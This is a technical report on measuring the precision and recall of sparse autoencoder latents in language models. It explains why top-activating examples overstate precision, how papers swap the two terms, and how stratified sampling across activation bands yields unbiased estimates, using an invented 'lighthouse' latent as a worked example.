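# Estimating the precision and recall of sparse autoencoder latents: sampling design and base rates

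## What precision and recall mean for a latent

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can recognise and name. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers rarely mean much. The usual theory is that a model represents more concepts than its vector has entries, so the concepts lie along directions that involve many entries and overlap a little. Training a sparse autoencoder is a way to search for those directions.

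The autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant to each result and sets every negative result to zero. This produces a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each number in the list. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt vector and, in the classic design, penalises large numbers in the list, which keeps most of them at zero. Each place in the list is a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", a word also used for the concept itself. A latent fires when its number, called its activation, is above zero.

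Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Their three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. One latent fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on discussions of brain science.

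A second language model usually writes these descriptions, called labels, because a million latents are too many to go through by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) show the labelling model forty short passages where a latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it to describe briefly what the passages share. They put the cost at $200 per million latents. The resulting label is a hypothesis based on forty examples, though the latent may fire many thousands of times.

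We can test the hypothesis by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of firing passages that contain the labelled concept. Recall is the share of passages containing the concept on which the latent fires. A label can score perfectly on one and poorly on the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example in which a unit in an image-recognition network fires on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. With the label "animal", precision is 100% because everything the unit fires on is an animal, but recall is only 50%. With the label "dog", recall is 100% but precision is 67%.

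Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the latent is used. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a latent for harmful requests. Studying this latent may reveal how the model handles harmful requests in general if it fires on all of them, but if it fires on only some, the findings apply more narrowly to those inputs. Examining the passages on which the latent fires would not reveal the requests it misses.

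### What counts as one example

Both definitions are stated in terms of passages, and both treat the latent's firing and the concept's presence as yes-or-no. This involves several choices, each of which can change the measured precision and recall.

A latent has an activation on each token, but most concepts describe longer stretches of text, so measuring precision and recall requires choosing a unit to count. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives each string a single value, the highest activation over all its tokens. Paulo and colleagues test labels on both passages and tokens. In their "detection" test, a language model decides whether a whole passage should make the latent fire; in "fuzzing", it decides whether the marked tokens are the right ones. A label that names the right tokens but the wrong surroundings can score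 well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection. For latents with labels such as "lighthouses" or "harmful requests", the passage is the natural unit, and a latent fires on a passage if its highest activation there exceeds the threshold.

The length of the passage matters too, because a latent's activation on a token depends on the text before it. Tian and colleagues cut out snippets with ten tokens on either side of a firing token, and found that many latents no longer fired on their own examples. They kept only latents that fired on at least 90% of their snippets and had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text. Together, these conditions removed an average of 35% of latents in their smaller autoencoders and 79% in the ones with a million latents. A latent tested on short passages can therefore seem to miss its concept because the context it needs has been cut.

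The next choice is the threshold, which is commonly zero. Huang and colleagues use zero for neurons, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use it for latents in a synthetic-data benchmark. But what a zero threshold means depends on the autoencoder. The TopK design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so whether a latent fires depends on how strongly other latents activate. A variant called BatchTopK selects the largest activations across a whole batch of text, so a latent can fire on a passage in one batch but not in another. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) removes this dependence on the batch after training by using a fixed threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest activation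 kept in each held-out batch.

Other papers deliberately use a higher threshold. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a latent as active only when its activation exceeds the median of all positive activations in its autoencoder. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) counts the top 5% of a neuron's activations as firing. This fixes every neuron's firing rate at 5%, which matters for rare concepts, as the arithmetic below shows.

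A latent's firing rate and precision also depend on the corpus, the body of text from which the passages come. Paulo and colleagues ran an autoencoder with 131,000 latents over 10 million tokens of web text. In pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents never fired, compared with 5% in pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. On a different corpus, closer to the autoencoder's training data, 1% never fired even with the short pieces. Precision would vary in the same way. The same lighthouse latent would have higher precision on a corpus of sailing magazines than on the web at large, because the magazines would mention lighthouses more often.

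Finally, a judge, either a person or more often a language model, has to interpret the label and decide whether the concept is present. Huang and colleagues point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" is unclear about whether 2000 counts. Templeton and colleagues used a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text) instead of a yes or no. The same latent may have a precision of 80% under a lenient judge and 60% under a strict one.

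### The table and the identity

Once those choices are fixed, every passage in the corpus falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it contains the concept and whether the latent fires on it. This section and the ones that follow use an invented latent labeled "lighthouses" as an example. The corpus holds 10,000,000 passages, of which 8,000 contain the concept. The latent fires on 10,000 passages, of which 4,000 contain the concept.

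| | Lighthouse present | Lighthouse absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Latent does not fire | 4,000 | 9,986,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 9,992,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision, from the top row, is 4,000 out of 10,000, or 40%. Recall, from the left column, is 4,000 out of 8,000, or 50%. Prevalence is the share of all passages that contain the concept, here 8,000 in 10,000,000, or 0.08%. The firing rate is the share of all passages on which the latent fires, here 0.1%. That rate is not especially low for a real autoencoder, since Paulo and colleagues put firing passages at less than 0.01% of the relevant text for each latent.

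Precision and recall have the same numerator, the passages where firing and concept coincide, and this ties the four quantities together. Write F for firing and C for the concept. The probability that a random passage has both is P(C given F) × P(F), by the definition of conditional probability. It is also P(F given C) × P(C). Setting the two equal gives

**precision × firing rate = recall × prevalence.**

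For the lighthouse latent, 40% of 0.1% and 50% of 0.08% both equal 0.04%, or the 4,000 passages in the top left cell.

The identity sets upper limits on precision and recall that depend only on prevalence and firing rate. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, precision cannot exceed prevalence divided by firing rate. The lighthouse latent fires on 10,000 passages, but the corpus has only 8,000 lighthouse passages, so its precision cannot be above 80%. Likewise, recall cannot exceed firing rate divided by prevalence. A latent that fires on one passage in a million can have a recall of at most 0.1% for a concept found in one passage in a thousand.

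A simulated neuron from Yan and colleagues shows how severely a fixed firing rate can limit precision. The neuron fires on 90% of the passages that contain its concept, but the concept has a prevalence of only 0.1%, and the top-5% rule fixes the firing rate at 5%. Precision is therefore 90% × 0.1% ÷ 5%, or 1.8%. Even perfect recall would raise it only to 2%, so the low precision comes mostly from a threshold that is far too loose for such a rare concept.

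Rearranging the identity shows that precision divided by prevalence equals recall divided by firing rate. Both ratios compare the latent with one that fires at random, and for the lighthouse latent both are 500. A latent that fired on 10,000 passages at random would fire on about eight that contain a lighthouse, while this one fires on 4,000. A precision of 40% is thus compatible with a very strong association between latent and concept. However, 60% of the passages on which the latent fires contain no lighthouse, so its firing alone is not a reliable sign that a passage contains one.

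The 6,000 firing passages without a lighthouse are spread unevenly over the range of activation. The table below divides the 10,000 firing passages into deciles of 1,000, ordered from strongest to weakest activation. The second column gives the share of passages in each decile that contain the concept. The last two columns give what precision and recall would be if the threshold were raised so that only that decile and the stronger ones counted as firing.

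| Decile of activation | Concept present | Precision with threshold here | Recall with threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 98% | 98.0% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 90% | 94.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 86.0% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 77.0% | 38.5% |
| 5 | 35% | 68.6% | 42.9% |
| 6 | 22% | 60.8% | 45.6% |
| 7 | 15% | 54.3% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 10% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 9 | 6% | 44.0% | 49.5% |
| 10 (weakest) | 4% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

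The figures are made up but the slope is not fanciful. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge latent were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones took in other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. They also observed that rounding weak activations down to zero can make a latent more specific without much harm to the rebuilding of the activation vector. In the lighthouse table, discarding the weaker half of the firing passages lifts precision from 40% to 68.6% and costs about seven points of recall. (The two numbers meet at the eighth decile because the latent then fires on 8,000 passages, exactly as many as contain the concept. The identity requires it.)

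The design of the autoencoder can produce a similar trade-off. *A is for Absorption* (2024) treats latents as detectors of a word's first letter. The latents had high precision and low recall in autoencoders that let few latents fire at a time, and low precision and high recall in autoencoders that let many fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduce the pattern in synthetic data, where they know which concepts are present and need no judge. A latent's precision is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the corresponding recall.

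### Why papers swap the names

Published work swaps these definitions of "precision" and "recall" about half the time, mainly because the terms come from the study of classifiers, where one thing is the prediction and another is the truth. With a latent and a label, either can be treated as the prediction.

One can treat the latent as a detector of the concept, or the label as a predictor of the latent. In the first framing, the concept is the truth and firing is the prediction, so the 6,000 firing passages without a lighthouse are false positives and the 4,000 lighthouse passages on which the latent does not fire are false negatives. In the second, firing is the truth and the label predicts that the latent will fire wherever there is a lighthouse, so the 6,000 passages become false negatives and the 4,000 become false positives. Oikarinen and colleagues, who explain this in an appendix,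 call the choice between the two framings arbitrary.

They choose the label as the predictor, so they use "recall" for the probability of the concept given firing, which is 40% for the lighthouse latent. Yan and colleagues, the same three researchers listed in a different order, define this probability as "precision" in a paper from the same year. That paper is also slightly inconsistent in its own usage, citing an earlier study of vision networks by Zhou and colleagues as an example of precision in one place and of recall in another.

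| Work | Share of firing passages with the concept | Share of concept passages with firing |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Gao and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Yan and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | precision | recall |
| Templeton and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |

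From here on, this report uses the detector convention, in which precision is the probability of the concept given firing. Results reported under the other convention need translating. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, and reported a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. In the detector convention, the neurons had a recall of 64% and a precision of 50%. Gao and colleagues warn that overly broad labels have "good recall but poor precision", and cite a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" but has a label covering every "stop". As a detector of "stop", that neuron has excellent precision and poor recall. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the same under either convention (44% for the lighthouse latent), so it is safer to compare across papers.

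The evaluation framework *FADE* (2025) scores labels for "clarity", "responsiveness", "purity" and "faithfulness". Purity is related to precision, but *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that it is an average precision, which measures how well the label separates firing from non-firing examples when they are ranked. It is therefore not the share of firing passages that contain the concept.

"Specificity" is the easiest of these terms to misread. Templeton and colleagues use it to mean that the concept is reliably present when the latent fires, which is precision. In statistics and medicine, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. For the lighthouse latent, that is 9,986,000 out of 9,992,000, or 99.94%. This figure is nearly useless for judging the latent, because almost every passage in the corpus lacks a lighthouse and leaves the latent at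 zero. A latent that fired on 10,000 passages, none of which contained a lighthouse, would still reach 99.90%. "Sensitivity" is less confusing because it means recall in interpretability as well as in statistics and medicine. However, Tian and colleagues use it for how often a latent fires on texts similar to its own firing examples, which they measure without labels.

Confusing the two kinds of specificity leads to errors. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) studied neurons in a network that classifies photographs of scenes. One neuron had the label "buffet", and its activation exceeded a fifth of its maximum on 12.4% of images without a buffet. The paper wrongly concludes that when the neuron passes this level, a buffet has been detected and the detection is "wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". The 12.4% is a share of the images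 without buffets, but the chance that a detection is wrong is a share of the images on which the neuron passes this level. Suppose that one image in a hundred shows a buffet and that the neuron detects every one. Among 10,000 images there would be 100 correct detections and about 1,225 false ones, so 92% of detections would be wrong. The two shares differ by a larger factor for the lighthouse latent, which fires on 0.06% of the passages without lighthouses, while 60% of its firings are wrong.

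### Which parts of the table are cheap

Some cells of the table take more work to fill than others. A single run of the language model and the encoder over the corpus records where every latent fires and how strongly. This involves no judgement, so the row totals (10,000 and 9,990,000), the firing rate and the boundaries between the deciles are all exact.

A judge must decide which column each passage belongs in. For one latent, a language model could label all 10,000 passages that make the latent fire, which would give its precision on this corpus, subject to labelling errors. Doing the same for a million latents that fire as often would take 10 billion judgements. Templeton and colleagues had a model score roughly 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which they had chosen for their straightforward meanings.

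Recall is harder to estimate. Half of the lighthouse passages are among the 9,990,000 on which the latent does not fire, and their zero activations don't distinguish them from the rest. Gao and colleagues define precision as the share of concept passages on which the latent fires, which is recall in our terms, and call it "extremely expensive to evaluate" when GPT-4 does the predicting. They instead used labels made of token patterns with wildcards, which a program can match against text without a judge. Labels in ordinary English can't be matched this way, so both precision and recall have to be estimated from a sample. The activations take very little compute to obtain and can be used beforehand to choose which passages to sample.

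## Why top-activating examples overstate precision

The quickest way to check a label is to read the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. The lighthouse latent has a true precision of 40%, but its 20 strongest passages would almost certainly all mention a lighthouse, which suggests a precision of about 100%.

The judge labeled the 20 passages correctly. They are the top 0.2% of the 10,000 on which the latent fires, and nearly every passage in that slice contains a lighthouse. But only 4% of passages in the weakest decile contain one, and the top 20 include none from that decile. If 20 passages were drawn uniformly from all those on which the latent fires, eight would contain lighthouses on average, and all 20 would do so in about one draw in 90 million.

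Reading further down the list barely helps. The top 1,000 passages still give 98%, so a thousand judgements produce a very exact estimate of precision among the strongest activations rather than among all activations. A bigger corpus makes the problem worse, because with ten times as much text the latent would fire on about 100,000 passages and the top 20 would be an even smaller fraction of them.

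The top-20 figure is correct only for a detector that uses the same latent with its threshold set just below the twentieth-strongest activation. That detector would find at most 20 of the 8,000 lighthouse passages, a recall of at most 0.25%.

The size of the error depends on how steeply precision falls as activation weakens. If a latent were equally precise at every activation strength, its top examples would be as good as any others for estimating its precision.

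### The BERT illusion

Top examples misled researchers before sparse autoencoders came into use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT's last layer by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. In Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what particular songs mean. In Wikipedia, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking an object out of a case or a pocket. Anyone who had looked at just one of these datasets could have confidently written a label that didn't fit the top examples from the other two.

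Other neurons behaved similarly to neuron 221. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top examples and which were random. Both found a shared pattern in the top examples for 80% of 25 randomly chosen neurons, and in 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

The researchers also tried 33 random directions in BERT's activation space. There is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything, yet both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of these directions, slightly more than for the neurons. A clear theme among the top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that a unit detects that theme.

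The main explanation is geometric. BERT gives similar activation vectors to sentences with similar content, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the choice of dataset determines which neighbours come out on top. (The researchers list annotator error as a third cause.)

A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, whereas a latent is at zero on nearly all of them, so these percentages can't be carried over to latents. But scores for latents also depend on the choice of text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the labels of about 250 latents in each of two language models, varying one part of the procedure at a time. For purity, a ranking-based measure related to precision and taken from *FADE*, the random draw of firing passages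 accounted for 67% of the variance in scores in one model and 62% in the other. The design of the autoencoder accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any of the four scores tested. The paper also compared two general collections of web text and found that the ten best-scoring latents on each overlapped less than expected by chance.

None of this was visible in the average scores. In the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four quite different corpora, one of them computer code. An average over many latents can be stable even when the score for an individual latent depends heavily on which passages the researcher sampled.

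### The Golden Gate Bridge dispute

Templeton and colleagues did look below the top examples. The judge for their four latents was Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, and its 0-to-3 scale had these grades:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the context |
| 1 | Related to the context, but only vaguely or not near the token where the latent fires |
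| 2 | Loosely related to that token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent |

They then plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation. Strong activations fitted the labels very well, and the fit worsened as activation weakened. Calculating precision from these scores requires deciding which ones count as the concept being present. A passage about another San Francisco landmark might score 1 or 2, but it does not mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

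Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the decline, each with different implications for fixing it. If activation strength reflects the model's confidence, a higher threshold would remove the doubtful cases. If the latent responds most to central examples and weakly to related ideas, or if the label is slightly wrong in a way that shows up mostly at low activation, a broader or better label could raise precision without changing the threshold. If the autoencoder separated the concepts badly, or if overlapping directions interfere with the latent, no label would fit the resulting noise. Some weak activations do seem distantly related to the concept. For example, a latent for transport infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

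The plot shows the quality of firings at each strength, but overall precision also depends on how many firings occur at each strength. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, centres its criticism on this point. It argues that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the Golden Gate Bridge is irrelevant to the text on a median firing of the latent named after it, and that the label fits only at very high activations, which it estimates are less than 10% of the total. That estimate is rough because it was read by eye from a published graph. The reasoning is still sound, because a latent that is accurate only when it fires strongly, and seldom fires strongly, has low overall precision.

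The post also objects to how Anthropic displayed the weaker examples. They were sampled from evenly spaced intervals of activation rather than from deciles, so a nearly empty interval at the top supplied as many examples as a full one at the bottom. Suppose the upper half of the lighthouse latent's activation range holds only its 500 strongest passages, 495 of which mention lighthouses. The lower half holds the other 9,500, of which 37% mention lighthouses. A reader who saw equal numbers from each half would find lighthouses in about 68% of them, compared with the true 40%.

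Anthropic's paper anticipated this kind of criticism. It says it does not expect very weak activations to mean much, and that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This is plausible because the decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation, so a firing at a tenth of the strength adds a tenth as much to the reconstructed vector. A commenter under the post made a similar argument and suggested weighting each firing by its activation when computing the percentage. Another comment proposed treating the latent as active only above about half its maximum activation.

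Each strong activation may matter more than a typical one, yet the strongest may still account for little of a latent's total effect. If the 20 strongest lighthouse passages had ten times the average activation, they would supply only 2% of the latent's total. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured something similar in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each test image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for an average of 1.5% of its total effect, so each mattered about seven or eight times as much as the average image. But the top 10% accounted for only 31%, and the half that activated the neuron least still accounted for 23%.

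Weaker activations may also correspond to a different concept. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activation and to dog-like animals at lower activation. Neurons in an image classifier are active on far more inputs than latents are, so the exact shares may not hold for sparse autoencoders. But they do show that we can't assume the impact of the strongest examples matches the impact of the whole unit.

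The defence works when the user states a threshold and then applies it. Suppose that a monitor flags a passage only when the lighthouse latent's activation reaches the top three deciles. Its precision is 86%, and the thousands of weak false firings don't matter because the monitor ignores them. Its recall is only 32%, however, and the two figures should be reported together. The threshold should be a fixed number rather than half the maximum activation, because the maximum can only rise as the corpus grows. Activation-weighted precision is also a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know what the latent mostly contributes to the model, as long as nobody reads it as the chance that a given firing is correct.

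The defence fails when any firing counts as a detection. The LessWrong post gives the example of shutting down an AI system when its "code error" latent fires too much. If the latent often fires weakly on correct code, the alarm will be wrong most of the time, however good the top examples look. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors.

The same problem arises when researchers use latents to study data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses latents to measure which concepts occur in a body of data, and by default it ignores how strongly the latents fire, because the meaning of activation strength is poorly understood. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a latent as firing on a stretch of text if its activation is above zero on any token. Both choices are legitimate, but they make precision over all firings the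 relevant measure, which is 40% in the lighthouse example.

### Measurements across activation bands

Later studies have tested labels within separate activation bands on many more latents. For each of more than 500 latents, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten firing passages from each decile of activation and 100 passages on which the latent did not fire. In their detection test, a "yes" on a firing passage amounts to a judgement that the label applies, so the share of "yes" answers within a decile is roughly the precision in that decile. They call this share sensitivity because they treat the label as the predictor.

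One study compared labels based on only the strongest-activating passages with labels based on passages from the whole activation range. Both kinds did worse in the weaker activation deciles, but the labels from the strongest passages declined more. Those labels were concise and specific, and they were better at rejecting passages on which the latent did not activate, but they missed much of what it responds to. The researchers note that a test on only the top-activating examples would not have revealed this problem.

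Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which are related networks that predict a model component's output from its input. They tested about 500 latents in each, again with firing passages from ten bands of activation strength. As activation weakened, label accuracy fell more slowly for the transcoders, so a comparison based on top examples would understate their advantage.

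These results depend on both the quality of the label and the coherence of the latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested coherence without using labels. They showed a person or a language model four passages on which a latent fires, all from the same decile of activation strength, plus one "intruder" on which it doesn't, and asked which was the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Over 56 latents from a small language model, the two researchers, acting as the human judges, were right 65% of the time overall and 78% in the strongest decile. Language models were also less accurate in the weaker deciles, but they stayed well above chance there, and above 75% for the most interpretable latents.

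That is encouraging about weak activations, but it does not show that a label based on the top examples fits them. Four weak passages could share an obvious pattern that differs from the one in the strong passages. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two examples. One latent's strongest activations were about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seemed to concern international conflict in general. Another latent activated most strongly on the Space Shuttle, and more weakly on the word "shuttle" in contexts unrelated to space and on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with one of the shuttles.

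Paulo and Belrose tested directly whether a latent's meaning drifts with activation strength. They used five passages that all activated the latent, four from one decile of activation strength and an intruder from another. If the latent meant the same thing at every strength, the intruder would be impossible to spot. With four passages from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With the strengths reversed, its accuracy fell to about 13%, below chance, likely because the weak passages are more varied and a strong one does not stand out among them. One would expect this asymmetry if a latent has a clear core meaning and a loose collection of weaker associations.

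### Labelling and testing on the same passages

So far the label has been fixed in advance. In practice, a person or model writes it, often after reading the same top passages later used to test it, which makes the test partly circular. If the 20 strongest lighthouse passages all came from guides to the coast of Maine, a labelling model might write "lighthouses in Maine". This label would fit all 20 passages but not the latent's activations on lighthouses elsewhere.

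The BERT experiment suggests how large the effect can be. When annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for a random direction, an average of 6.9 of the ten fitted it. Someone who named the direction after the pattern and tested the name on the same sentences would report a precision of 69% for a random direction. When annotators found a pattern in ten random sentences, an average of 5.1 fitted it. A test on new sentences would avoid this bias, because the annotators could not have chosen the pattern to fit them.

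Some recent work still uses the same top examples to interpret latents and to evaluate them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) interprets each latent using the 50 image patches in its test set that activate it most strongly, then measures the effect of removing selected latents on those same patches. This experiment measures the latents' influence on the network rather than their precision, but its results also cover only the strongest activations, as the paper acknowledges.

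Testing a label on held-out passages, which were not used to write it, removes the circularity. These passages should also come from different documents where possible, because web text contains many copies and near-copies, and a "new" passage could otherwise be one that the labelling model had already read. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) discards snippets that differ only in capitalization or spacing before keeping up to 12 of the strongest examples for each latent.

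Even when top examples are used only for labelling, they can also produce labels that are too narrow, which shows when the labels are tested on held-out passages. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates artificial texts that activate a latent as strongly as possible. For 31% of 512 latents, the best of eight such texts produced a higher activation than anything in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. A language model then wrote labels from the strongest generated texts, and a judge used the labels to predict which held-out passages from the corpus would make the latent fire. The judge accepted 38% of the firing passages, compared with 71% when the labels were based on examples from the corpus. The paper describes this as worse recall, but in the detector convention the narrower labels give the same latents lower precision.

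However, a label with higher precision is not necessarily better. The narrow labels were also better at ruling out passages on which the latent did not fire. By contrast, the label "text" would have 100% precision for every latent in a language model but explain nothing. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the whole range of activation are sometimes too broad in this way.

Held-out passages can still be an unfair test of a label if they come from the top of the activation range. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a labelling test that uses two of each latent's strongest passages, two sampled in proportion to activation, and ten random ones. The first two groups favour strong firings. If a researcher wrote the lighthouse label from the 20 strongest passages and tested it on another 20 from the same decile, the expected precision would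 still be about 98%. *DECODE* (2026) instead takes its examples from across the range of activation strengths.

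## Sampling across the whole activation range

A researcher can sample across the whole activation range in at least four ways: draw uniformly from the passages on which the latent fires, take ten passages from each decile of activation strength, take the same number from each of several equal-width activation intervals, or draw passages with probability proportional to their activation. All of these samples include weak firings, which the top 20 leave out, but they do not all estimate the same quantity. For the lighthouse latent, which has a precision of 40%, the share of sampled passages with a lighthouse would average 40% under uniform or decile sampling, 73% with equal-width intervals and 66% with draws in proportion to activation.

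### What each design estimates

Uniform sampling gives each of the 10,000 firing passages the same chance of selection, so the share of the sample that contains the concept is an unbiased estimate of precision. With 100 passages, its standard error (the typical gap between the estimate and the true value) is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100), or 4.9 percentage points.

The sample must be drawn uniformly from the passages on which the lighthouse latent fires, because it fires on only one passage in a thousand in the corpus. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that fires on about 0.01% of tokens, at mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. A random sample of the corpus would probably include neither. A label that covered only Socrates would then look perfect, because a judge using it would answer "does not fire" for every passage and always be right. Sampling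 firing tokens instead of passages would over-represent passages that dwell on lighthouses, because a passage with five firing tokens would be five times as likely to be drawn as a passage with one.

Decile sampling estimates the same 40%. Each decile holds 1,000 of the lighthouse latent's firing passages, so taking ten from each still makes every passage equally likely to be chosen. But the sample can no longer contain too many strong or weak firings by chance, which lowers the standard error.

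Equal-width intervals over-represent strong firings, as in the earlier example that split the range into two halves. Suppose now that the lighthouse latent's activations run from 0 to 1, with a less lopsided spread:

| Activation | Firing passages | With a lighthouse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
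| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 6,000 | 920 | 15.3% |

Reading 20 passages from each interval and averaging the results would give 73% on average. A passage in the strongest interval is 60 times as likely to be selected as one in the weakest. The 73% is the chance of finding a lighthouse if we first pick an activation level at random, with all levels equally likely, and then pick a passage near that level. That number has no obvious use. The five separate shares are more useful, since they show how precision depends on activation strength. Multiplying each share by its interval's fraction of the firing passages (1%, 9%, 10%, 20% and 60%) and adding the results gives the overall 40%. This takes no extra judgements, because the run over the corpus has already counted the passages in each interval.

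The intervals also depend on the strongest activation. Suppose the corpus had one more lighthouse passage, with an activation of 2. The intervals would double in width, the weakest would hold 8,000 passages and one would be empty. That one passage in 10,001 would raise the plain average over the four occupied intervals from 73% to 80%. Zhang and Wang make a related objection to an older OpenAI scoring method, which divides activations into fixed levels relative to the unit's maximum. An outlier can put activations of quite different strengths in the same level.

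Sampling in proportion to activation estimates activation-weighted precision, the share of the latent's total activation that falls on passages with the concept. If we assign every passage the midpoint of its interval (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1) as its activation, the firing passages have a total activation of 2,420, of which 1,608 (66%) comes from passages with a lighthouse. The weakest interval holds 60% of the firing passages but would supply only a quarter of the draws.

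A uniform sample can produce the same figure if each passage is weighted in proportion to its activation, so one set of judgements can provide both numbers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported both for a slightly different test. Claude wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. For latents that fired on only one sentence of a pair, Claude then looked at other examples of the latent firing and guessed which sentence had activated it. Anthropic averaged the results once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to activation. For the lighthouse latent, the equally weighted and activation-weighted figures would differ by 26 points, which clearly shows that the weak firings are much worse than the strong ones.

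### The stratified estimator

Statisticians call bands such as deciles or intervals "strata", and sampling separately from each band "stratified sampling". *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) works out how to use stratified sampling to estimate a classifier's accuracy when labelling is expensive, with strata based on the classifier's own score. The results apply directly to estimating a latent's precision, because precision is the accuracy of the prediction "this passage contains the concept" over the passages on which the latent fires, and activation takes the place of the classifier's score.

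Let Wₖ be the share of all firing passages that lie in band k, nₖ the number that the judge reads from that band, and p̂ₖ the share of those that contain the concept. The estimate of precision is

**p̂ = Σ Wₖ p̂ₖ**

This is the calculation that turned 73% back into 40%. It is unbiased however many passages come from each band, as long as every band supplies at least one and the draws within a band are uniform. The variance is

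**Var(p̂) = Σ Wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ) ÷ nₖ**

where pₖ is the true precision in band k, and the standard error is the square root. (The formula leaves out a small correction that matters only when the judge reads a large fraction of a band.) Since pₖ is unknown, we estimate the variance by using p̂ₖ in its place and dividing by nₖ − 1 rather than nₖ. A band therefore needs at least two passages before we can say anything about its contribution to the error.

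For ten lighthouse passages from each decile, every Wₖ is 0.1 and every nₖ is 10. Adding up pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the ten deciles gives 1.281, so the variance is 0.01 × 1.281 ÷ 10, or 0.00128, and the standard error is 3.6 points. The same 100 judgements spent on a uniform sample give 4.9 points, and it would take about 187 uniform draws to match the decile design. When each band supplies passages in proportion to its size, the reduction in variance is

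**Σ Wₖ(pₖ − p)² ÷ n**

where p is the overall precision and n the total number of passages. The reduction thus depends on how much precision differs between bands. For a latent that was equally precise at every strength, deciles would bring no benefit, but they would do no harm either.

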